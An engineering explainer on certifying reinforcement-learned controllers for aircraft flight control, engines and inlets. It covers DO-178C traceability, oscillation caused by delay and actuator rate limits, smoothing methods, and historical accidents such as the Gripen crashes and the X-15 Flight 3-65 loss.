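# Safety assurance of learned controllers in aircraft engines, inlets and flight control

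## What a learned controller is and what aviation demands of one

A learned controller is a control law whose parameters are set by training, on data or in a simulator, rather than derived and tuned by an engineer. The law is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have built such controllers to move an aircraft's control surfaces, meter fuel to its engines and manage the flow in its air inlets. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that a regulator would accept, that a controller is safe to use. Much of the difficulty with learned controllers arises because aviation's assurance methods were developed for control laws that people write and can explain line by line.

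### Feedback loops and gain scheduling

A controller works in a feedback loop. Sensors measure what the aircraft or engine is doing, the controller compares the measurements with a command and computes a correction, and an actuator, such as a hydraulic ram or a fuel valve, carries it out. The aircraft or engine responds, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025) gives figures for one such loop, which controls the pitch of a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology flies for research. The measured pitch angle reaches the controller about 90 milliseconds late, and the pitch rate 15 milliseconds late. The elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, can move no faster than 20 degrees per second. These small delays and the limit on elevator speed matter because a late correction can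 push the aircraft the wrong way.

A conventional linear controller computes its output u from the error e, the gap between command and measurement:

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to its accumulated history and the third to its rate of change. P, I and D are the gains, and tuning means choosing their values. Neumark's baseline controller for the Citation uses two of these formulas in series. The outer one turns an error in pitch angle into a desired pitch rate, and the inner one turns an error in pitch rate into an elevator deflection. The controller has five non-zero gains in total, and an engineer can say what each one does.

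A controller needs different gains in different flight conditions. The force that a given elevator deflection produces grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a controller tuned for slow flight would overreact in fast flight. The standard remedy is gain scheduling, in which engineers approximate the aircraft's behaviour with a linear model at each of many combinations of speed, altitude and loading, tune a set of gains for each model, and have the flight computer interpolate between the sets. Neumark acknowledges that the technique is reliable, but it depends on the aircraft still resembling the models. Ice, a damaged surface or a partial loss of lift changes the dynamics, and the tuned gains may then perform badly enough that a pilot has to take over. Engineers could tune extra sets for particular faults, but they could never list every fault in advance.

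### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula and its gains with a policy, a function from measurements to actuator commands. The function is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. A network with six inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,673 parameters.

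Neumark's pitch controller shows the parts of the procedure. The state, meaning the information available to the policy at each step, consists of six numbers: pitch rate, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), pitch angle, commanded pitch angle, measured elevator position and the last elevator command. The action is the next elevator command. After each action a simulator computes how the aircraft moves over the following hundredth of a second and returns a reward,

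r = −(180/π)·(θ − θc)²

where θ is the pitch angle and θc the commanded angle, both in radians. An error of one degree costs about 0.017 per step. The reward never falls below −1, a floor that it reaches at an error of about 7.6 degrees. The policy also receives −1 if the pitch rate exceeds 10 degrees per second, or if the angle of attack or pitch angle exceeds 10 degrees, and the run then stops.

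Each such run is an episode, which here lasts up to ten seconds and has a new pitch command to follow. The goal of training is to maximise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards discounted. Neumark's discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward one second ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a second network (the critic) to estimate the return after an action, and adjusts the policy's weights towards actions with higher estimates. During training, random variation in the actions lets the algorithm try ones that the current policy would not take. Each policy trained for 320,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of simulated flight.

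The engineer chooses the reward, the simulator, the network's size and the training settings, but does not specify how the policy should fly. The weights result from those choices and from chance. A badly chosen reward can therefore produce a policy that earns a high score but flies badly. Pitch angle changes slowly compared with pitch rate, so a policy can hold the angle close to its target while the nose bobs violently up and down. Neumark added the limit on pitch rate so that the reward would not favour this behaviour.

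### Frozen policies and online adaptation

Once training ends, engineers can fix the weights and install the result as a frozen policy, so that the function they test on the ground is the same one that runs in flight. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call this a static model, meaning that neither its parameter values nor its architecture changes after offline learning or in service. With the random variation switched off, a frozen policy returns the same command whenever it receives the same inputs (and, in networks with internal memory, the same recent history).

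Online adaptation changes the controller's parameters or its internal model during flight. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, describe two main forms. Suppose the aircraft obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state, u is the control input, and f and g are not known exactly. In indirect adaptation, a network estimates f and g from flight data, and a conventional formula uses the estimates to compute u. In direct adaptation, the network's output shapes u directly.

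A controller that adapts in flight might cope with damage that no simulator included, but it needs different evidence because the control law in use after ten minutes of flight may be one that nobody has tested. Assurance then has to cover the learning rule and show that it cannot lead to dangerous parameters from any starting point and under any disturbance in the operating domain. Designers often supply a stability proof that the tracking error stays bounded, but such proofs rest on assumptions, for example that sensors measure every relevant state. Emami and colleagues warn that fast direct adaptation acts like a very high gain, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the model omits. When NASA flew adapting networks on a modified F-15, they improved pitch control after simulated structural damage, but there were occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations after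 control-surface faults.

A frozen policy avoids these hazards at the price of depending on its simulator, which never matches the aircraft exactly.

### Flight control, engines and inlets

In flight control, the policy commands the elevators, ailerons and rudder, either directly or by setting target rotation rates for an inner loop. The aircraft must follow the pilot or autopilot without exceeding its structural and aerodynamic limits.

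An engine controller sets fuel flow and the angles of adjustable vanes that steer air through the compressor, to deliver the thrust the pilot selects. It cannot measure thrust in flight, so it works from shaft speeds, pressures and temperatures. Adding too much fuel too quickly overheats the turbine or causes surge, in which the flow through the compressor breaks down and reverses. Too little fuel can put the flame out. Conventional designs run several linear regulators in parallel, one for thrust and others to keep the engine within its limits, and select among their fuel demands at each moment.

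Inlets matter most on supersonic aircraft. A jet engine's compressor normally needs subsonic air, so the inlet slows the flow through shock waves, and movable ramps, cones and bypass doors keep those shocks in position. If the shocks move forward out of the inlet (an unstart), airflow and thrust drop suddenly. The controller must also keep the flow reasonably even across the engine face, since uneven flow brings the compressor closer to surge. Uneven flow is also a problem in curved inlets on subsonic aircraft.

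Designers give three reasons for wanting learning in these places. One is nonlinear behaviour, which a linear model describes only over a tiny range or not at all. For example, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned policy with a conventional nonlinear law to recover an aircraft from a spin. The tests included 1,000 simulated recoveries from random speeds, flow angles and rotation rates. Methods without learning can also deal with nonlinearity. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, for instance, cancels much of it by calculation, but Neumark points out that this method requires knowing how strongly each control surface acts on the aircraft, and a fault is likely to change that.

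Faults are the next reason. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies for a small uncrewed aircraft with failing actuators. In their best designs, a second network adjusts the policy's internal parameters to suit the failure. These policies also handled failures that varied over time, which training had not included. This is encouraging, but the results come from simulation. The objection to tuning gains fault by fault also applies, because training can include only the faults that somebody thought to simulate.

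The remaining reason is computing time. A detailed simulation of turbulent flow in an inlet can take hours to reproduce a fraction of a second, which is far too slow for a control loop. Training moves the slow calculation to the ground, and evaluating the small network described above in flight takes about 4,500 multiplications.

### Failure categories and development assurance levels

Civil regulators start from the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes by severity and sets a maximum probability for each. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the probabilities in the table, which are averages per flight hour. The last two columns give the matching development assurance level and the number of objectives that software at that level must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard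 for airborne software.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
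| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ or less (for reference) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

The catastrophic figure means that nobody should expect the event during a fleet's whole life. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once. There is also a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however low its calculated probability. The rule covers powerplant installations as well as flight controls. A controller with full command of a large aeroplane's elevators would normally fall under Level A, because a wrong command at low altitude could destroy the aircraft.

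Probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. But a mistake in a requirement or a program is present in every aircraft from the first flight, and it causes trouble whenever the triggering conditions arise. Engineers used to find such mistakes by exhaustive testing, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems. For these systems, engineers use development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them, implementing them and verifying the result. This process is more rigorous when the worst possible failure is more severe.

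For software, FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises DO-178C as guidance for that process. The central idea of DO-178C is traceability. A system requirement ("hold the commanded pitch angle") leads to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones precise enough to program from ("multiply the pitch error by 8"), then to lines of code and to tests. Every requirement must have code that fulfils it, and every line of code must trace back to a requirement, because a line without one might do something that nobody asked for.

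*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) writes out the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the argument has two main premises: the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Levels C and above add low-level requirements and a software architecture between the high-level requirements and the code. The argument depends on a separate safety process getting the system requirements right. Holloway and Graydon also found that in many places neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why meeting the listed objectives is enough. When a step's contribution to safety has not been explained, it is hard to design an equivalent for learned controllers.

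### Why trained weights break the chain

The program that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace. In each layer it multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, and every line of code has an obvious purpose. But the weights determine the controller's behaviour, and no individual weight traces to a requirement.

DO-178C allows software to load numbers as data, and it requires such data to be correct and complete. A gain schedule can meet this requirement because an engineer can recompute each entry from the linear model for its flight condition. No comparable calculation exists for a single weight among 4,673, and "correct" has no clear meaning for it.

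Structural coverage, a standard check on testing, also gives engineers almost no information about a neural network. For conventional software at the higher levels, engineers measure the share of the code's statements and decisions that the tests have exercised. An unexercised branch points to a missing test or to code that should not exist. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

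One response is to treat the training data as the low-level requirements. Agogino and colleagues do this for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples of correct answers, but they still conclude that traceability cannot support assurance as it does for conventional software. Their report does not cover reinforcement learning, where the argument is weaker because there are no labelled examples and the nearest thing to a detailed specification is the reward together with the simulator. The reward and simulator do not fully determine the policy that training produces. Neumark trained ten policies of one design that differed only in their random starting weights, and four met his thresholds for tracking accuracy and smoothness at some point in training.

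The break in the chain is smaller for control than for image recognition, the example Agogino and colleagues give. The top of the chain remains intact because engineers can state in numbers what a pitch controller should do (its overshoot, settling time and largest permitted elevator rate) and measure whether it does so. But the lower links are missing, and without them engineers have no assurance that the controller does nothing unintended between the tested points.

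By late 2026 learned controllers had flown on research and military test aircraft, including a small uncrewed aeroplane in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), but regulators were still working out how to approve them for civil use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts only offline supervised learning and excludes Levels A and B. This rules out a reinforcement-learned policy with full authority over a large aeroplane's elevators.

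## Oscillation: how it starts, how it is measured and how it is prevented

Learned controllers often drive their actuators rapidly back and forth when a slow, steady movement would do. This wears out hinges and valves and overheats motors. In the worst case, the aircraft begins to oscillate and the controller's corrections keep the motion going. Training can produce a policy that shakes the actuators because the reward penalizes this too little, or one whose output changes sharply when its inputs change slightly. Sensor noise, delay and limits on actuator speed, which are present in every aircraft, can make the second kind of policy oscillate.

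### Rewards that tolerate shaking

Without Neumark's limit on pitch rate, training would give a policy little incentive to stop bobbing, because a fast swing in the rate barely moves the angle. Suppose the nose swings at 2 cycles per second with a peak rate of 10 degrees per second. The angle then moves only 10/(2π × 2), or about 0.8 degrees, either side of its target. Under Neumark's reward, the penalty for an error of that size is about 0.01 per step, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1.

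A learned controller can oscillate even when the dynamics are simple. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which the controller receives the gap between a position and its goal, and its action is added to the position, so the ideal action equals the gap. The algorithms tested instead learned to act almost like a switch, jumping between large positive and large negative actions and overshooting the goal each time.

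The scale of the reward matters as well as its form. Before building the pitch-angle controller, Neumark trained pitch-rate controllers with several rewards, including −e² and −57.3e², where e is the error in pitch rate. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, so the larger factor gives accuracy more weight. In the training conditions, the larger factor cut the average tracking error from 1.7% to 0.3% of the command, with almost the same amount of elevator movement. Neumark then simulated faster flight, in which each degree of elevator had about twice the effect. The policy trained on −e² stayed smooth, but the best policy trained on −57.3e² changed its elevator command by an average of nearly 13 degrees every hundredth of a second. The Citation's real elevator can move 0.2 degrees in that time.

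### Steep responses and sensor noise

Neumark plotted each policy's elevator command against pitch rate to find out why one policy oscillated. Near zero pitch rate, the oscillating policy's curve was much steeper, so the policy acted like a high-gain linear controller. The more powerful elevator raised the gain of the whole loop further. Steepness is probably not the full explanation, because a conventional linear controller stayed smooth in the same test.

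Steepness also determines how much sensor noise reaches the actuators. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rate of change of the action a as

da/dt = J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt)

where s is the true state, ε is the sensor error and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. Large slopes amplify noise along with real motion. When Neumark added sensor noise and bias to a simulation of the Citation, the average speed of one network's elevator commands rose from 0.016 to 0.45 radians per second.

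### What delay costs

A feedback loop works because the correction opposes the error. If the correction to an oscillation arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late, it pushes the same way as the error. The oscillation then continues or grows if the loop's gain at that frequency is at least one. Engineers therefore calculate the phase margin, which is the extra lag that would bring the total to 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, where the gain equals one. A typical design value is 45 degrees.

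A delay of τ seconds takes up a fraction f·τ of each cycle at frequency f, so

phase lag = 360 × f × τ degrees.

At 1 Hz, the Citation's 90-millisecond delay in measured pitch angle adds 360 × 1 × 0.09, or about 32 degrees, of phase lag. A loop with crossover at 1 Hz, designed with a 45-degree phase margin and no allowance for the delay, would have 13 degrees left. At 0.3 Hz the same delay adds only about 10 degrees of lag. Steeper policies usually have higher crossover frequencies, so delay reduces their phase margin more, and a simulator without delays does not show this reduction.

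### What a rate limit costs

A rate limit also adds lag, but only when commands are large or fast. To follow a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency f, a control surface has to move at up to 2πfA. A surface with a rate limit R can therefore follow it only up to

f = R/(2πA).

For a limit of 20 degrees per second and an amplitude of 5 degrees, this gives 0.64 Hz.

Above that frequency, the surface falls behind the command. Once 2πfA exceeds about 1.86 times R, the surface constantly moves at full speed and traces a triangle wave with a peak of R/(4f). It reverses only when the returning command meets it, so it lags the command by arccos(R/(4fA)). At 1 Hz, the Citation's rate limit adds no lag to a 3-degree command and 34 degrees of lag to a 6-degree command. For a 10-degree command it adds 60 degrees, which exceeds the 45-degree margin. The same formulas apply to fuel valves and inlet ramps,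 which also have rate limits.

A loop can thus be stable for small movements and unstable for slightly larger ones. The National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, part of a 1997 US study, compares the transition to a cliff, because an aircraft can handle well moments before a severe oscillation. The oscillation typically grows into a limit cycle whose size depends on the rate limit.

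### Fly-by-wire accidents

Pilot-induced oscillation is older than learned controllers. It can start when a control surface reaches its maximum speed. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical signals connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot may not feel that the surface has reached this limit. The pilot sees a late response and corrects harder, which makes the surface lag further behind the stick.

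Saab lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters in this way. On 2 February 1989 the first prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land from its sixth flight, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. It crashed at Linköping, and Aviation Safety Network (2010) records that the pilot escaped with a broken arm.

The same pilot was displaying a production Gripen over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigators' report, says he left a slow turn by briefly pushing the stick fully to the right. He reversed the stick after about 20 degrees of roll, but the aircraft still rolled some 20 degrees past level. It then pitched up unexpectedly and swayed in roll and pitch until he ejected. About 15 people reported injuries, mostly slight. An analysis quoted by the National Academies found that the effective delay between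 stick movement and pitch acceleration rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800 when the control surfaces were at their rate limits. At 0.5 Hz, this increased the phase lag from under 18 degrees to about 144.

Statens haverikommission attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. Flight International reported that Saab's remedy was new software with 11 filters that limit the stick commands as the control surfaces approach their maximum speeds. The software eliminated the delay when a pilot quickly reversed the stick.

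The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed on 25 April 1992 after a low pass at Edwards Air Force Base. It began to pitch up and down about 40 feet above the runway and hit the ground after four or five cycles. The National Academies report that the tail surfaces swung by about 20 degrees either way at 0.67 Hz. A sine wave of that size and frequency requires a peak rate of 84 degrees per second, but the tail's limit was 60. A change in stick response also helped start the oscillation. When the pilot raised the landing gear with thrust vectoring switched on, the flight computer made the stick response much more sensitive, and small stick movements then nearly saturated the tail.

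Pilots closed the loop in these accidents, but a steep policy can have the same effect because its large, quick corrections saturate the control surface just as a pilot's do.

### Measuring smoothness

Tracking error alone can miss an oscillation. In one simulation, Neumark raised the delay before the elevator received each command from 10 to 50 milliseconds. The tracking error rose only from 10.3% to 10.8%, but the policy's commands went into a sustained oscillation. Control activity, the mean absolute change in command per second, reveals it:

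CA = (1/N) · Σ |δₜ − δₜ₋₁| / Δt

Here δₜ is the elevator command at step t, Δt is the length of a step and N is the number of steps. In that test, control activity rose from 0.031 to 0.47 radians per second, exceeding Neumark's acceptance limit of 0.1. The formula uses the command rather than the elevator's actual position because a slow elevator can smooth out large, rapid changes in the command.

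Other measures start from the frequency spectrum, which splits the command signal into sine waves. Mysore and colleagues define a smoothness score,

Sm = (2/(n·fₛ)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the component at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of components and fₛ is the sampling frequency. Lower scores are smoother. They did not look for a single peak because network commands often spread their unwanted movement across the whole spectrum. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

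For a single sine wave, both measures are proportional to amplitude times frequency, so they cannot distinguish a useful 5-degree movement at 0.2 Hz from a 1-degree tremor at 1 Hz. Engineers need the spectrum to tell the two apart. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) uses the spectrum this way and shows that a simulated swimming robot moved at generally higher frequencies when trained without smoothing.

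### Penalising changes in action

The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. Mysore and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). Training maximises

J − λ_T·‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S·‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

where J is the ordinary objective, π is the policy and s̄ is a random state close to sₜ. The first penalty discourages differences between successive actions, and the second discourages different actions in similar states. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strength.

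A quadrotor drone flown with CAPS drew an average of 4.9 amperes, compared with 22.9 under Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller that relied on an elaborate reward. CAPS also cut the smoothness score, on which lower is smoother, by 96%. However, its average error in rotation rate was 9.3 degrees per second, compared with 5.2 for Neuroflight and 5.0 for a conventional linear controller. Using only the penalty on changes between successive actions gave a smaller error than full CAPS (7.8) but a much noisier control signal. The loss of accuracy was acceptable on the drone, but an aircraft that has to stop a sudden pitch-up near the ground may need the quick, large commands that the penalty suppresses.

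Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in how fast the command moves, so a steady ramp is not penalised. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) introduced ASAP, which combines a similar penalty with one that pulls each action towards a prediction made from the preceding state. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) smooths the critic instead, because a critic that pulls the policy in different directions at neighbouring states trains it to oscillate. The resulting policies were about as smooth as those from methods that penalise the policy.

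Ahn and colleagues returned to using only the successive-action penalty in their method, CATS. They raise its weight steadily from zero so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Across ten combinations of task and algorithm, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by 63% on average with no loss of return, and training took about 20% longer. They also proved that this penalty limits how much the policy's actions differ between some neighbouring states. If two states can lead to the same next state, pulling the action in each towards the action in that next state also pulls the two actions towards each other. The effect may weaken where states share few successors.

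The table shows the results for one task, a simulated two-legged walker. The noisy tests added random errors of up to half each input's normal standard deviation.

| Method | Return | Smoothness score | Return with noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,510 | 1.68 | 1,652 | 2.31 |
| CAPS | 3,626 | 0.51 | 2,398 | 0.96 |
| L2C2 (penalises differences between nearby states) | 3,342 | 1.74 | 1,554 | 2.24 |
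| ASAP | 3,754 | 0.49 | 2,079 | 1.20 |
| LipsNet++ (penalises steepness) | 2,344 | 0.99 | 2,109 | 1.46 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 0.41 | 2,427 | 1.12 |

The 95% intervals on the noise-free returns are about ±530 to ±670, so only LipsNet++ differs clearly from no smoothing. CAPS was the smoothest under noise. The ranking may not apply to aircraft, because the comparison used only standard simulated benchmarks such as walking robots and a pendulum. These penalties act on averages over the states that occur in training, so they guarantee nothing about other states.

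### Limiting steepness

A bound on the network's slope gives a firmer guarantee. The Lipschitz constant L of a policy is the smallest number for which

|π(s₁) − π(s₂)| ≤ L·|s₁ − s₂|

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 2, a sensor error of 0.1 degrees can change the elevator command by at most 0.2 degrees. Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, but multiplying together the greatest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound, which training can hold down.

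A cap that is too low removes gain the aircraft needs. Neumark's linear controller has proportional gains of 8 and 1.8 in series, so it initially commands 14.4 degrees of elevator per degree of pitch error, up to a limit of 5 degrees. A policy with L = 2 could not respond nearly as strongly to small errors. LipsNet++ penalises steepness during training without enforcing a fixed cap. Its results were mixed in Ahn and colleagues' tests. With one algorithm, it improved both return and smoothness on a four-legged robot but made both worse on a pendulum.

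### Filters and reward terms

A low-pass filter on the policy's output reduces fast movements but adds lag. A simple filter with a corner frequency of 3 Hz cuts a 10 Hz tremor to 29% of its size and adds 18 degrees of lag at 1 Hz. Added to the 32 degrees from the Citation's delay, that would use up the whole 45-degree margin.

Filters can also destabilize a policy trained without them. When Mysore and colleagues added several filters to a well-trained policy on their toy task, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused complete loss of control. Training with the filter but without showing the policy its recent history could prevent learning altogether, because the current measurements no longer determined what would happen next. With the history included, training worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

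Changes to the reward are easier to make, but they also have drawbacks. Training runs stop at Neumark's pitch-rate limit of 10 degrees per second, so the policy is never trained to recover from a faster rotation.

Neumark also tried a penalty that subtracted a tenth of the change in elevator command from the reward. With a larger penalty, the policy could get a higher reward by keeping the elevator still. With the one-tenth penalty, the policy moved the elevator no less than the other policies did on the training task. On a sudden step command, it moved the elevator 17–19% less than policies trained without the penalty, but its tracking error was 2.7%, compared with 1.0–2.0% for those policies.

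### Testing for oscillation

Near a single flight condition, a frozen policy often behaves like a set of fixed gains. Engineers can calculate its slopes there and use them in a standard phase-margin calculation, then repeat this across the operating domain. If the policy has internal memory, they have to linearise that too. Slopes at isolated points can miss abrupt changes between them, so it helps to map the policy's commands over the whole range of inputs. Neumark's maps showed that one policy had learned a false limit on negative elevator deflection, at about half the true one.

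In a frequency sweep, the tester adds a sine wave to the command, slowly raises its frequency and records the gain and lag of the response. The lag from a rate limit depends on the wave's amplitude, so the tester has to repeat the sweep with larger waves.

Engineers use describing-function analysis to calculate how the loop behaves during large movements. They replace the rate limiter with its gain and lag for a sine wave of a given amplitude, using formulas such as the arccos formula above. They then search for an amplitude and frequency at which the whole loop has a gain of one and a lag of 180 degrees, because a limit cycle can persist there. In an example from the National Academies, the loop could jump suddenly into a limit cycle only if its phase margin was below 20 degrees before the limiter saturated. The National Academies also cite a 1996 report by H. Duda of the German aerospace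 centre DLR on the Open Loop Onset Point, a parameter for predicting such problems.

Testers can also measure the margin without analyzing the network, by adding delay until the loop oscillates. The result depends on the simulator. With a command delay of 50 milliseconds, one of Neumark's policies oscillated indefinitely in a linear model of the Citation, but in a more detailed nonlinear model the oscillation died out after about 12 seconds.

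Gentle tests can miss a tendency to oscillate. The National Academies describe trials of a backup control system on the F-14 fighter that cut the tail's rate limit from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team approached a tanker's refuelling basket in careful stages, and the aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet away. On contact it oscillated so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail. On a similar later flight, the pilot's recorded inputs tripled in the last seconds. The first five test pilots of the Boeing 777 had no difficulty landing it. A pitch oscillation appeared later, and engineers reproduced it most effectively by asking a pilot to capture and hold an exact pitch angle on the runway. Tests of a learned controller therefore need large, abrupt commands and reversals, including at the speeds where the aircraft's control surfaces are most powerful.

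## Loss of control outside the trained conditions

A smooth policy with good margins can still lose control of the aircraft in conditions that training did not include. A neural network returns a command for any set of measurements, however far they lie from those in training. Far from the training data, the command depends largely on the type of unit in the network, and the aircraft's physics in that region has no influence on it. With ReLU units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the output eventually follows a straight line until it reaches the actuator limit. With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the output settles at a constant.

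### How a policy that tracks well can fail

A simplified loop shows what damage does to a frozen policy. Suppose the policy reduces an error e at a rate proportional to the error, and let b be the effectiveness of the control surface compared with its effectiveness in training:

de/dt = −b·k·e

With k = 1 per second and b = 1, the error halves every 0.7 seconds. If damage cuts b to 0.1, the error takes 7 seconds to halve, and turbulence may push the aircraft off target faster than the policy can correct it. If a fault reverses the control, so that b = −1, the error doubles every 0.7 seconds, and a policy with a higher gain loses control of the aircraft sooner. Faster flight raises b above 1, which brings back the risk of oscillation.

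Stall is a partial reversal of this kind. Beyond a certain angle of attack, raising the nose reduces lift, so a policy that pulls up to climb loses lift instead. Ice lowers this angle, usually without changing any measurement that the policy receives directly.

The equation also assumes that the surface can move as far as the policy commands. Once the surface reaches its stop, a larger error no longer produces a larger correction. A stable aircraft then drifts away from its command, and an unstable one diverges. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, limited the ailerons of a simulated Cessna Citation to 1 degree either way. When the commanded roll angle changed by 6 degrees, a policy trained with 10 degrees of aileron deflection available commanded nearly all 10.

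False sensor readings make the policy compute commands for a state the aircraft is not in. If an angle-of-attack sensor sticks at a high value, a policy that lowers the nose at high angles may keep lowering it because the reading never falls. Training with healthy sensors does not teach the policy to check one reading against another.

A controller can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. The reward depends only on the simulation, so a manoeuvre that works because the model is wrong scores as highly as one that would work in flight. Gavra and van Kampen suspect a mild form of this in their own results. The simulated aircraft damped out rapid control movements before they affected the flight path, so training did not discourage them.

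Online adaptation adds a further way to fail. One example is incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP), the method that Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, uses to adjust a controller in flight. IDHP estimates a matrix G, which gives the change in the aircraft's state per unit change in each control, and moves the controller's parameters θ in the direction

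(∂r/∂x + γλ)·G·(∂a/∂θ)

Here r is the reward, x is the next state, a is the action, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the critic's estimate of how future reward changes with the state. If the estimate of G has the wrong sign, each update tends to make the tracking worse. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's estimator runs at 100 steps per second and discounts old data by 2% per step, so its memory is about half a second. It can therefore correct its estimate after a sudden reversal if the aircraft stays under control in the meantime.

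### The X-15 accident

NASA lost an X-15 and its pilot on Flight 3-65, in an accident that involved failed adaptation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from a carrier aircraft to the edge of space and glided back. The dynamic pressure on it, which determines how strongly the control surfaces act, ranged from almost zero to about 1,890 pounds per square foot. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96, instead of a schedule of fixed gains. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 raised its gains until it detected signs of instability and then cut them. In the equation above, this kept b·k as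 high as was safe without measuring b. The gain therefore rose in thin air, where the surfaces had little effect, and had to fall as the aircraft re-entered thicker air. The system was reliable during the test programme and improved handling most during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams launched from a B-52 in an X-15 at about 45,000 feet. At 85,000 feet an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment distracted him and slightly degraded the controls, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The aircraft then drifted off its heading, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it pointed about 15 degrees to the right of its flight path. The drift continued until Adams was descending sideways. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a systems analysis of the flight, puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, where the aircraft entered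 a spin.

Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. He still had enough height to roll upright and pull out, but the MH-96 control system then went into a limit cycle. The timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives its rate as 26 degrees per second. The oscillation kept the MH-96 from lowering the pitch gain as the air rapidly thickened and the tail surfaces became more powerful. The gain stayed at a level suited to thin air, and the pitching grew. Adams died after aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft into several large pieces (The Aviationist, *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5*, 2017).

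The accident board concluded that Adams had misread his instruments, possibly while suffering from vertigo, and let the heading error grow. The MH-96 adaptive system did not start this sequence, but it removed a chance of recovery. Popular Science reports that the board recommended showing the aircraft's heading in the control room and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

Dydek and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with a nonlinear simulation of the aircraft and a detailed model of the MH-96. They also designed a replacement that they call provably correct. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and any model is hard to make accurate for an inverted dive after a hypersonic spin.

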